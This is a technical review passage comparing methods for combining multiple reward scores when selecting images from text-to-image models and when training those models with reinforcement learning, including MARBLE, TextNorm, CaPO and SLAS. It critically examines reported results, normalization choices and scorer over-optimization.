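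Ranks are useful only if the best candidates get different scores. When Rawal and colleagues had a vision-language model rate images from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for first place, and about 30% had at least 20 images tied for first. Their method keeps the better half of the candidates, has the model compare neighbours in the ranking, halves the set again and then has the model compare every remaining pair. Each comparison updates the images' Elo ratings, as used in chess. With 64 candidates, this takes 64 ratings and 168 comparisons, while comparing every pair from the start would take 2,016 comparisons. The method beat simple rating on all three of their metrics. However, it uses a single judge, so it improves one ranking in a mix but doesn't determine how to weight several.

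### Averaging softmax shares

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *TTS-VAR*, mixed HPS and ImageReward scores to select among images that Infinity was still generating. Their method starts with many unfinished images and ends with $N$ finished ones. At two intermediate stages, it randomly selects which images to continue, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ is normally 10. Early choices determine which images exist later, so the method does not select from a fixed pool, but the generator's parameters stay the same.

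Because the two scores have different ranges, Chen and colleagues mixed them by applying softmax to each scorer's values and averaging the results. The table includes a run from a separate experiment that used ImageReward alone with $\lambda$ reduced to 1.

| Finished images | Scorer | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ImageReward | 0.7403 | 1.4136 | 0.3106 |
| 2 | HPS | 0.7135 | 1.2246 | 0.3102 |
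| 2 | Both | 0.7238 | 1.3522 | 0.3088 |
| 2 | ImageReward, $\lambda$ = 1 | 0.7222 | 1.3459 | 0.3087 |
| 4 | ImageReward | 0.7437 | 1.4605 | 0.3112 |
| 4 | HPS | 0.7255 | 1.2812 | 0.3154 |
| 4 | Both | 0.7413 | 1.4128 | 0.3101 |
| 4 | ImageReward, $\lambda$ = 1 | 0.7418 | 1.4097 | 0.3099 |

On GenEval, the mix scores between ImageReward and HPS used alone. The obvious explanation is that ImageReward is better at detecting whether the right objects are present, and the mix gives it only half the weight. This doesn't explain the HPS scores in the last column, where the mix is below both. A compromise between the two scorers should have selected images with higher HPS scores than ImageReward did alone.

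Weaker selection explains the results better. With $\lambda$ at 10, an ImageReward lead of 0.5 makes an image about 148 times as likely to continue. After a softmax without the factor of 10, the same lead makes its ImageReward share only 1.6 times as large. HPS cosines get nearly equal softmax shares, so they add little to the mix except randomness. The mix should then behave like ImageReward with a low $\lambda$, and its results are almost identical to those for $\lambda$ = 1.

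Scale also affects how the two scorers compare when each is used alone. If HPS enters as a cosine, a lead of 0.01 makes an image only 1.1 times as likely to continue, even with $\lambda$ at 10. With two finished images, selecting by ImageReward raised the HPS score slightly more than selecting by HPS did. Chen and colleagues credit ImageReward with separating good images from bad ones more clearly and matching human preferences better, but some of that clearer separation may come from its larger scale. A fair test would give each scorer a $\lambda$ suited to its spread, then compare the mix with each scorer alone at equal selection strength.

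Stronger selection isn't always better, either. With four finished images, raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 10 increased ImageReward from 1.4500 to 1.4605 but lowered GenEval from 0.7465 to 0.7437. GenEval was lower still when an aesthetic predictor alone steered generation, at 0.6966 with two finished images and 0.6842 with four. A single unselected image scored 0.6946.

### Scoring against contrasting prompts

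The softmax in *TTS-VAR* compares images for one prompt. TextNorm, the method Kim and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead compares prompts for one image. For the prompt "a photo of two dogs", the contrasting prompts might be "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". Simple rules or a language model can supply them. If $s(x,p)$ is the score of image $x$ for its own prompt $p$, and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the contrasting prompts, the new score is

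$$\tilde s(x,p) = \frac{e^{s(x,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,p)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s(x,p_j)/\tau}}.$$

A high value means that the image fits its own prompt clearly better than the alternatives. Kim and colleagues compute this value for ImageReward and PickScore and average the two. For some sets of prompts, they also lower the reward by a penalty proportional to the variance between the two values.

As with softmax across images, the temperature $\tau$ has to suit each scorer. In the example with five prompts about a deer and an orange, two images have ImageReward scores of 1.750 and 0.377 for "a deer and an orange". With $\tau$ = 1, TextNorm turns these into 0.36 and 0.20. At the same temperature, TextNorm applied to PickScore without its factor $T$ gives both images 0.20, which is the chance of picking one of the five prompts at random.

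Unlike a z-score, TextNorm can change the order of images even with a single scorer. Suppose a score is the sum of an image's general appeal $a(x)$, which is the same for every prompt, and its fit to the prompt $f(x,p)$. Then $e^{a(x)/\tau}$ is a factor of every term in the fraction, so it cancels. To the extent that real scorers work this way, TextNorm removes the part of a preference score that rewards looks and leaves the part that measures prompt faithfulness.

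Over the whole benchmark, PickScore gave a matching image a higher score than a non-matching one 76.4% of the time. TextNorm raised this rate to 78.0% with contrasting prompts from a language model but lowered it to 64.1% with random ones. Adding ImageReward to the normalized PickScore raised the rate to 82.2%, so the second scorer contributed more than the normalization. The comparison doesn't include a plain average of the two scorers, which might have produced much of the same gain. Kim and colleagues also tuned the temperature and the penalty lightly on this benchmark, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

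Kim and colleagues also had people judge the selected images. For 90 prompts, annotators saw the four images that each rule ranked highest among up to 256 candidates. On prompt faithfulness, TextNorm won two to three times as often as it lost against ImageReward and PickScore, while its image quality was comparable or slightly lower. It did better than CLIP and BLIP-2 on both. The slight loss of quality is to be expected from a score that gives less credit for general appeal.

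### When the generator adapts to the score

Selection can only choose among images the generator already makes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by reinforcement learning, on 398 prompts with human labels. Overall, a person looking through up to three images from the original model finds a correct one as often as the trained model produces one in a single attempt. For prompts that specify positions, a single image from the trained model is correct 92% of the time, but a person finds a correct image among eight from the original model only 52% of the time, so no mix of scores could close the gap by choosing among those eight.

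The same restriction limits the damage from a bad score. Ma, Tong and colleagues point out that selected images remain within the generator's learned distribution, so selecting by aesthetics lowered CLIPScore by only about 2% instead of causing the collapse that Clark and colleagues saw in training. Riise and colleagues found that the best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Training has no such limit, because each update changes the images that the next update starts from. A weighting that looks harmless in selection may therefore still lead to reward hacking in training.

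Mixing scores can remain useful after training. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) trained models to fill in missing parts of images and got better results by averaging several scorers' preferences than by using one scorer. HPSv2 favoured bright, complex and vivid images, PickScore favoured dim, simple and muted ones, and the combination fell between them.

The balance between prompt faithfulness and image quality can shift even when the scoring rule stays the same. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on its own highest-scoring images, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on prompt faithfulness, with comparable or slightly better image quality. With reinforcement learning, its advantage in faithfulness was larger, but image quality fell. They suspect that the annotators whose labels they used for tuning had mainly judged whether images matched the prompt, and that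 reinforcement learning, as the stronger optimizer, improved faithfulness at the expense of quality.

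## Training experiments that compare weighted sums with other ways of combining rewards

To test a rule for combining rewards in training, researchers need separate runs that start from the same model and differ only in the rule. Such runs are expensive. Most of the available comparisons come from papers that propose a new method and use a weighted sum as the baseline, so the details of that baseline matter a lot.

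### How MARBLE combines rewards

In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards at once: PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, GenEval and an OCR score, which measures how accurately a text-reading program recovers the words that the prompt asks the image to display. They argue that weighted sums fail because many images are informative about only some of the rewards, so adding the rewards obscures what the model could learn from each image. For instance, a picture of a cat gives no information about text rendering, and a picture with perfect lettering may look ordinary.

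MARBLE builds on DiffusionNFT but keeps the rewards separate for longer. It converts each reward to z-scores among the images for a prompt, which gives every image five advantages, $A_1$ to $A_5$. For each reward it then computes a gradient $g_k$, the change to the model's parameters that training on that reward alone would call for. It divides each gradient by its length to get $\hat g_k$, and looks for the weighted average of these unit gradients that is as short as possible:

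$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k \hat g_k\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1.$$

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. The shortest average, $d^*$, satisfies $d^*\cdot\hat g_k \ge \|d^*\|^2$ for every reward, so unless $d^*$ is zero, a small enough step along it improves all five rewards on the current batch. MARBLE multiplies $d^*$ by the average length of the original gradients before updating the model.

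The coefficients depend only on the angles between the gradients. With two rewards, they are always 0.5 each because both gradients have length 1, so a developer who combines one faithfulness score with one aesthetic score gains nothing from solving for them. With three or more, rewards with similar gradients each get less weight, which counteracts the double counting of a trait they share. For example, if two gradients have a cosine of 0.7 and a third is perpendicular to both, the coefficients are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46.

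In the MARBLE run, HPSv2's coefficient stayed below 0.2 for most of training, while GenEval's often rose to about 0.3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that harder goals receive more emphasis. The difference could also arise from overlap between rewards, since HPSv2 probably pushes the model in much the same direction as PickScore.

Wi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation*, use a related idea that needs no extra gradients. They score each element of a prompt separately, such as an object, its colour or its position, and normalize each score as GDPO does. If $\bar\rho_k$ is reward $k$'s average correlation with the other rewards in the group, its weight is

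$$w_k = \frac{e^{1-\bar\rho_k}}{\sum_n e^{1-\bar\rho_n}}.$$

Two scores with a correlation of 0.7 and a third uncorrelated with both would get weights of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42, close to MARBLE's coefficients for the same pattern of gradients. Wi and colleagues report better results on three benchmarks of prompts with several elements. A weakness of both methods is that a scorer that responds mostly to noise can gain weight just as a neglected goal does, because it also disagrees with the other scorers.

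Computing a gradient for every reward is slow. Used at every step, it cuts MARBLE's training speed to 0.56 times that of a weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this cost by exploiting the fact that DiffusionNFT's loss $\ell$ depends linearly on the advantage, as long as the advantage stays within the clipping limit. Therefore

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \nabla \ell(A_k) = \nabla \ell\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big),$$

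and a single gradient computed from the weighted sum of the advantages replaces five. MARBLE solves for new coefficients only every ten steps, blends them with the old ones (70% old, 30% new) and reuses the result in between. This raises the speed to 0.97 times that of a weighted sum.

Most of MARBLE's updates are therefore weighted sums of z-scores, with weights that change slowly. The guarantee that every reward improves does not hold for these updates, because MARBLE calculates the weights from unit-length gradients on one batch and then applies them to gradients of unequal length on later batches.

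### Equal coefficients against the plain sum

The baselines scale the rewards differently. The plain sum adds the five rewards and computes one advantage from the total. Zhao and colleagues do not give its weights or the units of the scores. The run with weights of 1:1:1:2:2 uses the same kind of sum but doubles the weights of GenEval and OCR. The equal-coefficient run converts each reward to z-scores separately, as MARBLE does, and fixes every coefficient at 0.2. The staged run follows DiffusionNFT's hand-made schedule of stages.

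The table also includes results for the original model with and without guidance, a common sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. None of the runs used the last three scores for training. UniReward is a preference scorer built on a multimodal language model.

| Training | GenEval | OCR | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
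| None, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.237 | 0.204 | 20.51 | 5.13 | −0.58 | 2.02 |
| None, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.285 | 0.279 | 22.34 | 5.36 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
| Plain sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.267 | 0.300 | 21.53 | 6.15 | 1.16 | 3.04 |
| Weights 1:1:1:2:2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.271 | 0.285 | 21.06 | 5.91 | 1.19 | 3.13 |
| Equal coefficients | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.272 | 0.346 | 22.64 | 6.55 | 1.45 | 3.42 |
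| Staged | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.293 | 0.331 | 23.80 | 6.01 | 1.49 | 3.49 |
| MARBLE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.286 | 0.355 | 22.83 | 6.59 | 1.53 | 3.52 |

Zhao and colleagues compare MARBLE with each baseline but not the baselines with one another. In their results, the equal-coefficient baseline, which normalizes each reward separately, scored higher than the plain sum on six of the eight measures, including HPSv2.1 (0.346 against 0.300) and PickScore (22.64 against 21.53). It scored lower on GenEval (0.86 against 0.92) and slightly lower on OCR. Separate normalization therefore seems to have moved the model toward general image quality and away from the two rule-based checks.

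The effective weights would lead one to expect this. In a plain sum with CLIP-type scores, checks such as GenEval and OCR can supply nearly all the variance on prompts where they apply, while separate z-scores with equal coefficients give every reward that varies the same effective weight. Doubling the weights of GenEval and OCR, in the 1:1:1:2:2 setting, barely changed either score, which also fits if they already dominated. But without knowing the plain sum's units, this is only the most likely explanation. It is especially uncertain for PickScore, which could have had a wide spread of its own if the sum included its factor $T$.

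The model trained on the plain sum ended with lower PickScore and CLIPScore than the original model with guidance, even though both rewards were in the sum. Equal coefficients corrected this for PickScore but not for CLIPScore.

Normalization accounts for most of MARBLE's lead over the plain sum on several scores. Normalization with equal coefficients achieved 84% of the gain on HPSv2.1, 91% on the aesthetic score and 78% on ImageReward, but only 26% on CLIPScore. MARBLE's changing coefficients added 0.08 on GenEval and 0.07 on OCR. Larger fixed coefficients for GenEval and OCR might have done the same after normalization. Zhao and colleagues tried extra weight for these rewards only in the plain sum, so their results do not show whether the coefficients need to change during training.

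Staged training also did well, with the highest PickScore and CLIPScore in the table and a GenEval score that matches MARBLE's. Its main disadvantage is the work of designing the schedule, which often has to return to earlier rewards so that the model keeps its gains on them.

Scores differ as much between MARBLE's settings as they do between methods. When new coefficients made up 90% of the blend instead of 30%, HPSv2.1 fell to 0.292 and GenEval to 0.86, both below the plain sum's scores. Refreshing the coefficients every 20 steps instead of every 10 lowered HPSv2.1 to 0.332. Zhao and colleagues chose MARBLE's settings by comparing scores like those in the table, and they report no similar search for the plain sum apart from the 1:1:1:2:2 run. They also report no repeated runs. The full MARBLE method appears with two slightly different sets of results, including PickScores of 22.62 and 22.83,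 so small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Does a weighted sum work against some of its rewards?

According to Zhao and colleagues, the weighted sum's update has a negative cosine with at least one reward's own gradient in 80% of batches. A small step along that update would make that reward worse on that batch.

The figure comes from five batches, four of which had a negative cosine. If the batches were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 28% to more than 99%. The opposition was also fairly mild. The lowest cosine in each batch averaged −0.13, an angle of about 98 degrees, just past perpendicular. The average cosine over all five rewards was slightly higher for the weighted sum (0.46) than for MARBLE (0.40).

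The measurement probably describes the equal-coefficient run rather than the plain sum. Zhao and colleagues define the weighted-sum direction as the average of the five separate gradients, which is the equal-coefficient run's update if those gradients come from separately normalized advantages, as in the rest of their method. That run beat the plain sum on six of eight scores, so the conflicts cannot have been very damaging. They measured no conflicts in MARBLE's five batches, but this follows mathematically from using the shortest average and is not an independent finding.

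Another experiment gives more reason to doubt that these conflicts explain the plain sum's results. Solving for the coefficients at every step applies the guarantee to every batch, yet that run scored almost the same as the plain sum on HPSv2.1 (0.301) and GenEval (0.92), and slightly lower on PickScore (21.32). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise, since coefficients based on a single batch fluctuate a lot. If they are right, steady weights matter more than avoiding every conflict.

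Normalizing the gradients before solving for the coefficients seems to be essential. Zhao and colleagues say that without it, the lengths of the gradients dominated the solution and training failed.

### Human ratings of MARBLE's images

Zhao and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate 30 images from each of three models on a scale of 1 to 5, without telling them which model had made each image.

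| Training | Match with the prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.60 | 2.79 |
| Staged | 4.26 | 3.58 |
| MARBLE | 4.63 | 4.41 |

MARBLE scored 1.03 points higher than the plain sum on matching the prompt and 1.62 points higher on quality. These are large gaps, but Zhao and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and 30 images are few for a model that has to handle text, counting and general scenes. The study did not include the equal-coefficient run or the original model, so it supports MARBLE as a whole but does not show how much of the improvement came from normalization.

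They then calculated how closely each automatic score followed the ratings of individual images.

| Scorer | Correlation with rated match | Correlation with rated quality |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| UniReward | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| ImageReward | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, yet it predicted human ratings of prompt faithfulness better than CLIPScore did. Raters may have given attractive images credit for faithfulness, or some models may have made images that were both more attractive and more faithful. Part of HPSv2.1's leading correlation could also reflect differences between models rather than between images from the same model. The correlations pool images from three models, and average HPSv2.1 scores rank those models in the same order as the ratings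 do.

### A run that isolates per-reward normalization

Lu, He and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *CrossTimeEdit*. They trained a model to edit a recent street panorama to show the same place about a decade earlier. A multimodal language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored each result from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether it made the requested changes, whether it preserved the rest of the scene, and whether it looked clean and physically plausible. After supervised training, the team used reinforcement learning with GDPO's order of operations and weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

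They then repeated the reinforcement learning without normalizing each criterion separately. The overall score in the table is calculated by applying the same three weights to the average scores.

| Training | Requested changes | Preservation | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.919 | 6.698 | 6.543 | 6.759 |
| Reinforcement learning, scores added first | 8.148 | 7.433 | 7.432 | 7.755 |
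| Reinforcement learning, scores normalized first | 7.950 | 8.264 | 7.631 | 7.964 |

Normalizing each criterion's scores before combining them raised preservation by 0.83 and quality by 0.20, but lowered the score for requested changes by 0.20. Lu and colleagues explain that without this step, a criterion with widely spread scores could dominate the combined advantage. The results suggest that this criterion was requested changes, which also had the largest stated weight.

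More surprisingly, the run without separate normalization finished 0.21 points lower on the overall score, even though it was trained directly on that score if it kept the same weights. Normalization may therefore have made training more effective as well as changing the balance between the rewards. The difference could also be random variation, since Lu and colleagues report one run of each kind.

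All three scores come from one judge and use one scale, so their spreads probably differ far less than those of ImageReward and HPSv2. Normalization could matter more when combining scorers like those two. The same language model also supplied both the rewards and the test scores. Lu and colleagues found that its overall scores agreed with human preferences across models, but human votes comparing the two runs would be stronger evidence.

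### Choosing images by Pareto dominance

Other methods don't rely on a total score to decide which images training should encourage. One image dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Dominance depends only on the order of the scores within each reward, so their units cannot affect it.

Lee, Li and colleagues, in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, presented a method of this kind, CaPO, in 2025. They generated 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts and scored them with three models: MPS for general preference, VQAscore for prompt faithfulness and VILA for aesthetics. They then calibrated each score by converting it to the average predicted probability of beating the other images for the same prompt:

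$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $N$ is 16. Training uses pairs of images, one better and one worse, and teaches the model to reproduce the difference between their calibrated scores.

Calibration puts every score between 0 and 1 but does not make their spreads equal. A lead of 2 becomes a win probability of 0.88, while a lead of 0.1 becomes 0.52. The formula also treats differences between scores as log-odds, so Lee and colleagues had to adjust VQAscore and VILA, which are not trained to produce scores with that meaning.

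The experiments compared three ways of using the calibrated scores. The first adds up each image's scores and pairs the image with the highest sum with the one with the lowest. The second, Pareto selection, takes the better image of the pair from the upper front (images that no other image dominates) and the worse one from the lower front (images that dominate no other image). The third trains a separate model on each score and merges the three models. The table gives the percentage of images for which each scorer scored the trained model's output higher than the original model's.

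| Generator | Method | MPS | VQAscore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Sum | 61.2 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Merged models | 59.4 | 52.8 | 77.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Pareto selection | 61.2 | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Sum | 57.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Merged models | 59.4 | 54.9 | 67.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Pareto selection | 59.0 | 55.7 | 69.3 |

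Pareto selection matched or beat the sum in every column. Its largest advantage was 12.3 points, on aesthetics for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This may be because VILA's calibrated scores varied less than the others on that model's images, which would have given them little influence on the sum without reducing their influence on the Pareto fronts. Both methods used calibrated scores, so the experiment tests how to choose pairs and does not compare calibrated scores with raw ones.

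Combining the scorers was a better compromise than training on aesthetics alone. With Stable Diffusion XL, CaPO trained only on VILA won 83.1% of comparisons on aesthetics (VILA) but 49.6% on faithfulness (VQAscore). Using all three scorers with Pareto selection lowered the aesthetics win rate by 3.9 points and raised the faithfulness win rate by 5.0.

Dominance is a weak filter, however. If three scores were independent, about 6.5 of 16 images would be on the upper front on average, and as many on the lower one. A beautiful image that leaves out the main object can be on both fronts if it has the best aesthetic score and the worst faithfulness score. CaPO removes images that are on both fronts when it builds the two sets, but an image can still be in the upper set because of one excellent score, even if its other scores are mediocre.

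In *POCA*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied Pareto selection to GRPO for images that contain written text. They used rewards for accurate lettering, CLIP similarity and HPSv2.1, and gave an advantage of zero to any image on neither Pareto front. Compared with GRPO using an equally weighted sum, Pareto selection raised the share of fully correct lines of text on English prompts from 72.5% to 73.8%. CLIP similarity was slightly higher and the HPSv2.1 score slightly lower.

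Fan and colleagues then added a curriculum that moves from easy to difficult prompts, and accuracy reached 76.5%. About two thirds of the total gain therefore came from the choice of prompts rather than from how the rewards were combined. In their study with 22 participants, people preferred the full method to the GRPO baseline on text accuracy, prompt following and aesthetics.

Parrot, from 2024, uses dominance to select images for reinforcement learning and also trains a model that expands the user's prompt. Fan and colleagues describe their use of the worst images as an addition to Parrot's approach. BalancedDPO, from 2025, replaces dominance with a majority vote among the scorers on which image in a pair is better. Voting removes the problem of scorers using different units, but overlapping scorers still have too much influence. If two of three scorers mostly measure aesthetics, they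 can outvote the one that measures faithfulness every time.

### Different ceilings for different prompts

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer another explanation for why weighted sums fail. They point out that the best achievable score varies by prompt, and illustrate this with 50 images for each of 20 prompts. Many methods nonetheless minimize a loss with a single constant target $C$ for all of them:

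$$\mathcal L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x).$$

They argue that if $C$ is higher than a prompt's images can score while still looking good, training pushes the scores past that limit by exploiting the scorers' flaws, which is reward hacking.

A high target cannot cause the hacking, because the constant $C$ disappears when the loss is differentiated. The gradient is $\nabla\mathcal L = -\sum_k w_k\nabla R_k$, so training is the same for any value of $C$. Part of the argument still holds, since nothing in this loss makes training stop at a prompt's ceiling. With a squared loss such as $(C_p - R)^2$, where each prompt $p$ has its own target $C_p$, the gradient would shrink to zero as the reward $R$ approached the target.

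Their method combines several changes. Before training, they generate 50 images for each prompt and find the Pareto front of four scores. The scorers are CLIP, HPS and two from earlier work by Ba and colleagues, ICT for the match between image and text and HP for human preference. During training, they use optimal transport to match the scores of new images to points on the front. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for moving one set of points onto another while keeping the total distance as small as possible. They then train the model to reduce the squared distances between the matched points.

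Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also inspects sample images for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, it removes the scorer responsible and restores an earlier version of the model. In the reported run, it removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. From step 800, training continued with ICT and HP alone, using newly generated images that dominated others as targets.

The table compares each trained model with the original, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, on prompts from the Parti-Prompts collection. All figures are percentages of images. The weights are in the order ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS.

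| Training | Higher HP | Higher HPS | Higher ICT and HP | Higher on all four | Lower on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 90.26 | 57.29 | 36.15 | 13.73 | 4.11 |
| Sum, 1:1:1:1 | 52.08 | 82.97 | 26.59 | 12.68 | 3.19 |
| Sum, 2:3:2:3 | 56.43 | 86.03 | 28.31 | 13.42 | 2.57 |
| Sum, 4:4:1:1 | 57.23 | 79.90 | 29.53 | 12.44 | 3.74 |
| Sum with a ceiling per prompt | 56.86 | 82.48 | 29.84 | 13.66 | 3.49 |
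| Squared distance to each score's ceiling | 57.23 | 61.21 | 28.25 | 10.78 | 6.68 |
| Full method | 85.23 | 61.70 | 47.98 | 17.10 | 2.39 |

Adding only ceilings to the sum made almost no difference, with 13.66% of images improving on all four scores, compared with 13.42% for the best ordinary sum. With squared distances, the share fell to 10.78%.

The sums look badly scaled. HP rose on 90% of images when it was the only reward, but on 52% in the equally weighted sum, where HPS rose on 83%. For three prompts at step 300, HP's standard deviation was between 0.0005 and 0.0009, much smaller than that of HPS (0.007 to 0.01) or ICT (0.06 to 0.09).

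Spread alone doesn't explain the result, since ICT had the widest spread of the three but its score rose on only 51% of images. This training method differentiates the scorers, so each scorer's influence depends on the length of its gradient, and HPS probably had a much longer gradient than HP. Giving HP four times the weight of HPS changed little. Clark and colleagues used weights that differed by a factor of up to 200 for a similar method, so most of the useful range may be untested here. None of the runs normalizes the rewards or their gradients separately.

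Removing scorers made a larger difference than adding ceilings. Training toward the precomputed fronts improved all four scores on 7.35% of images without GPT-4o's checks and on 14.89% with them. The share that got worse on all four fell from 7.23% to 4.29% with the checks. Every weighted sum kept all its scorers, including the ones that cause hacking, so these runs don't show how much of the improvement depends on optimal transport. The measure in the fourth column also favours the full method, which ends by training on the two scores that measure uses.

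Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, considering both prompt faithfulness and visual appeal. They preferred the full method to the 2:3:2:3 sum 79.57% of the time, to the original model 76.34% of the time and to the model trained on HP alone 61.29% of the time. These results include no direct comparison between the baselines, but they suggest that the sum was no better than the original model and clearly worse than using only HP, one of the rewards in the sum.

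## Training experiments on dividing by the standard deviation

Normalizing each score separately keeps any one score from dominating the sum, but it can also turn trivial differences into large advantages. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* gives an example using CLIPScore. One group of four images scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and another scores 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both groups get advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342, although the gaps in the second group are a tenth as large and may be noise.

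The paper also proves that GRPO's expected advantage differs from the true one by two factors: $(G-1)/G$, which shrinks all advantages equally, and $1/(\sigma+\epsilon)$, which is large when a group's scores are close together. If $\sigma$ were the same for every prompt, the second factor would only change the size of the training steps. Because $\sigma$ varies, prompts whose images score almost the same influence the model as much as prompts whose images score very differently. Whether that does harm depends on how much of the small score differences is noise, which the proof cannot establish.

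### Training with and without the division

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *GARDO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GRPO with and without dividing by the standard deviation, and subtracted the group's mean in both cases. Each run used one reward, either an OCR score for legible text or GenEval. The other columns show measures not used in training. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

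| Reward | Division | Trained reward | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR | yes | 0.93 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| OCR | no | 0.92 | 4.88 | 22.05 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval | no | 0.94 | 4.91 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |

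Dropping the division lowered the trained reward by only 0.01, and the other five measures all fell less than they did with it. But most of the damage remained. In the OCR runs, the change recovered about half of the loss in aesthetic score and 13% of the loss in HPSv3. In the GenEval runs, it recovered only 6% of the loss in HPSv3. He and colleagues conclude that the change helps but is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

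A small penalty for moving away from the original model had a much larger effect. With the penalty and no division, every measure except diversity ended above its original value under both rewards. However, the trained rewards reached only 0.86 for OCR and 0.81 for GenEval.

Some of the benefit of dropping the division may come from weaker training, since a model that changes less keeps more of its original quality. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation within a group is at most about 0.5, and the advantages are at most about half as large without the division. However, optimizers such as Adam cancel most of a uniform change in scale, so weaker training may explain little of the difference.

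The division could matter more for noisier scorers than for OCR and GenEval. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that, for text, removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward was continuous and noisy, but had little effect when it was sparse and noise-free.

### Super-Linear Advantage Shaping

Super-Linear Advantage Shaping (SLAS), which *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* introduced in May 2026, goes further than dropping the division. Without the division, an image with a tenth of the lead gets a tenth of the reinforcement. SLAS reduces the effect of small leads even more by raising them to a power. If $d$ is an image's reward minus its group's mean, then

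$$A = \operatorname{sign}(d)\,|d|^{1+\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is positive. SLAS also scales by a standard deviation for the whole batch, so that the size of the training steps does not depend on the reward's units.

The table shows three rules applied to a batch that combines the two CLIPScore groups above. The paper does not report its value of $\gamma$, so the last row uses an assumed value of 1.

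| Rule | Wide group: best, second | Narrow group: best, second |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by each group's standard deviation | 1.34, 0.45 | 1.34, 0.45 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 1.89, 0.63 | 0.19, 0.06 |
| Raise to a power, then divide by the batch's | 1.99, 0.22 | 0.020, 0.002 |

The power in SLAS helps only if large leads are more reliable than small ones. He et al. show counterexamples, images that score high on the trained reward but very low on other scorers. SLAS would reinforce such images especially strongly. GARDO instead penalizes about 10% of the images in a batch, those that rank much higher on the trained reward than on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

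The SLAS experiments used HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore as rewards, with *DanceGRPO* as the baseline. The ratio of the weights was 1:1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.7:1.4 for FLUX.1 Dev. UniGenBench++ tests ten aspects of prompt faithfulness, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Generator | Training | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 0.42 | – | – |
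| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DanceGRPO | 0.51 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SLAS | 0.53 | – | – |
| FLUX.1 Dev | none | 0.66 | 61.08 | 69.22 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.64 | 65.72 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | SLAS | 0.67 | 62.60 | 68.32 |

On FLUX, HPSv2.1 rose under both DanceGRPO and SLAS, but CLIPScore rose only under SLAS, even though its stated weight was twice that of HPSv2.1 in both runs. SLAS still scored below the original model on counting and legible text. Its GenEval score for counting was 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the original model and 0.52 for DanceGRPO. On short prompts, its score for legible text fell from 37.64 to 28.16, the same score as DanceGRPO's.

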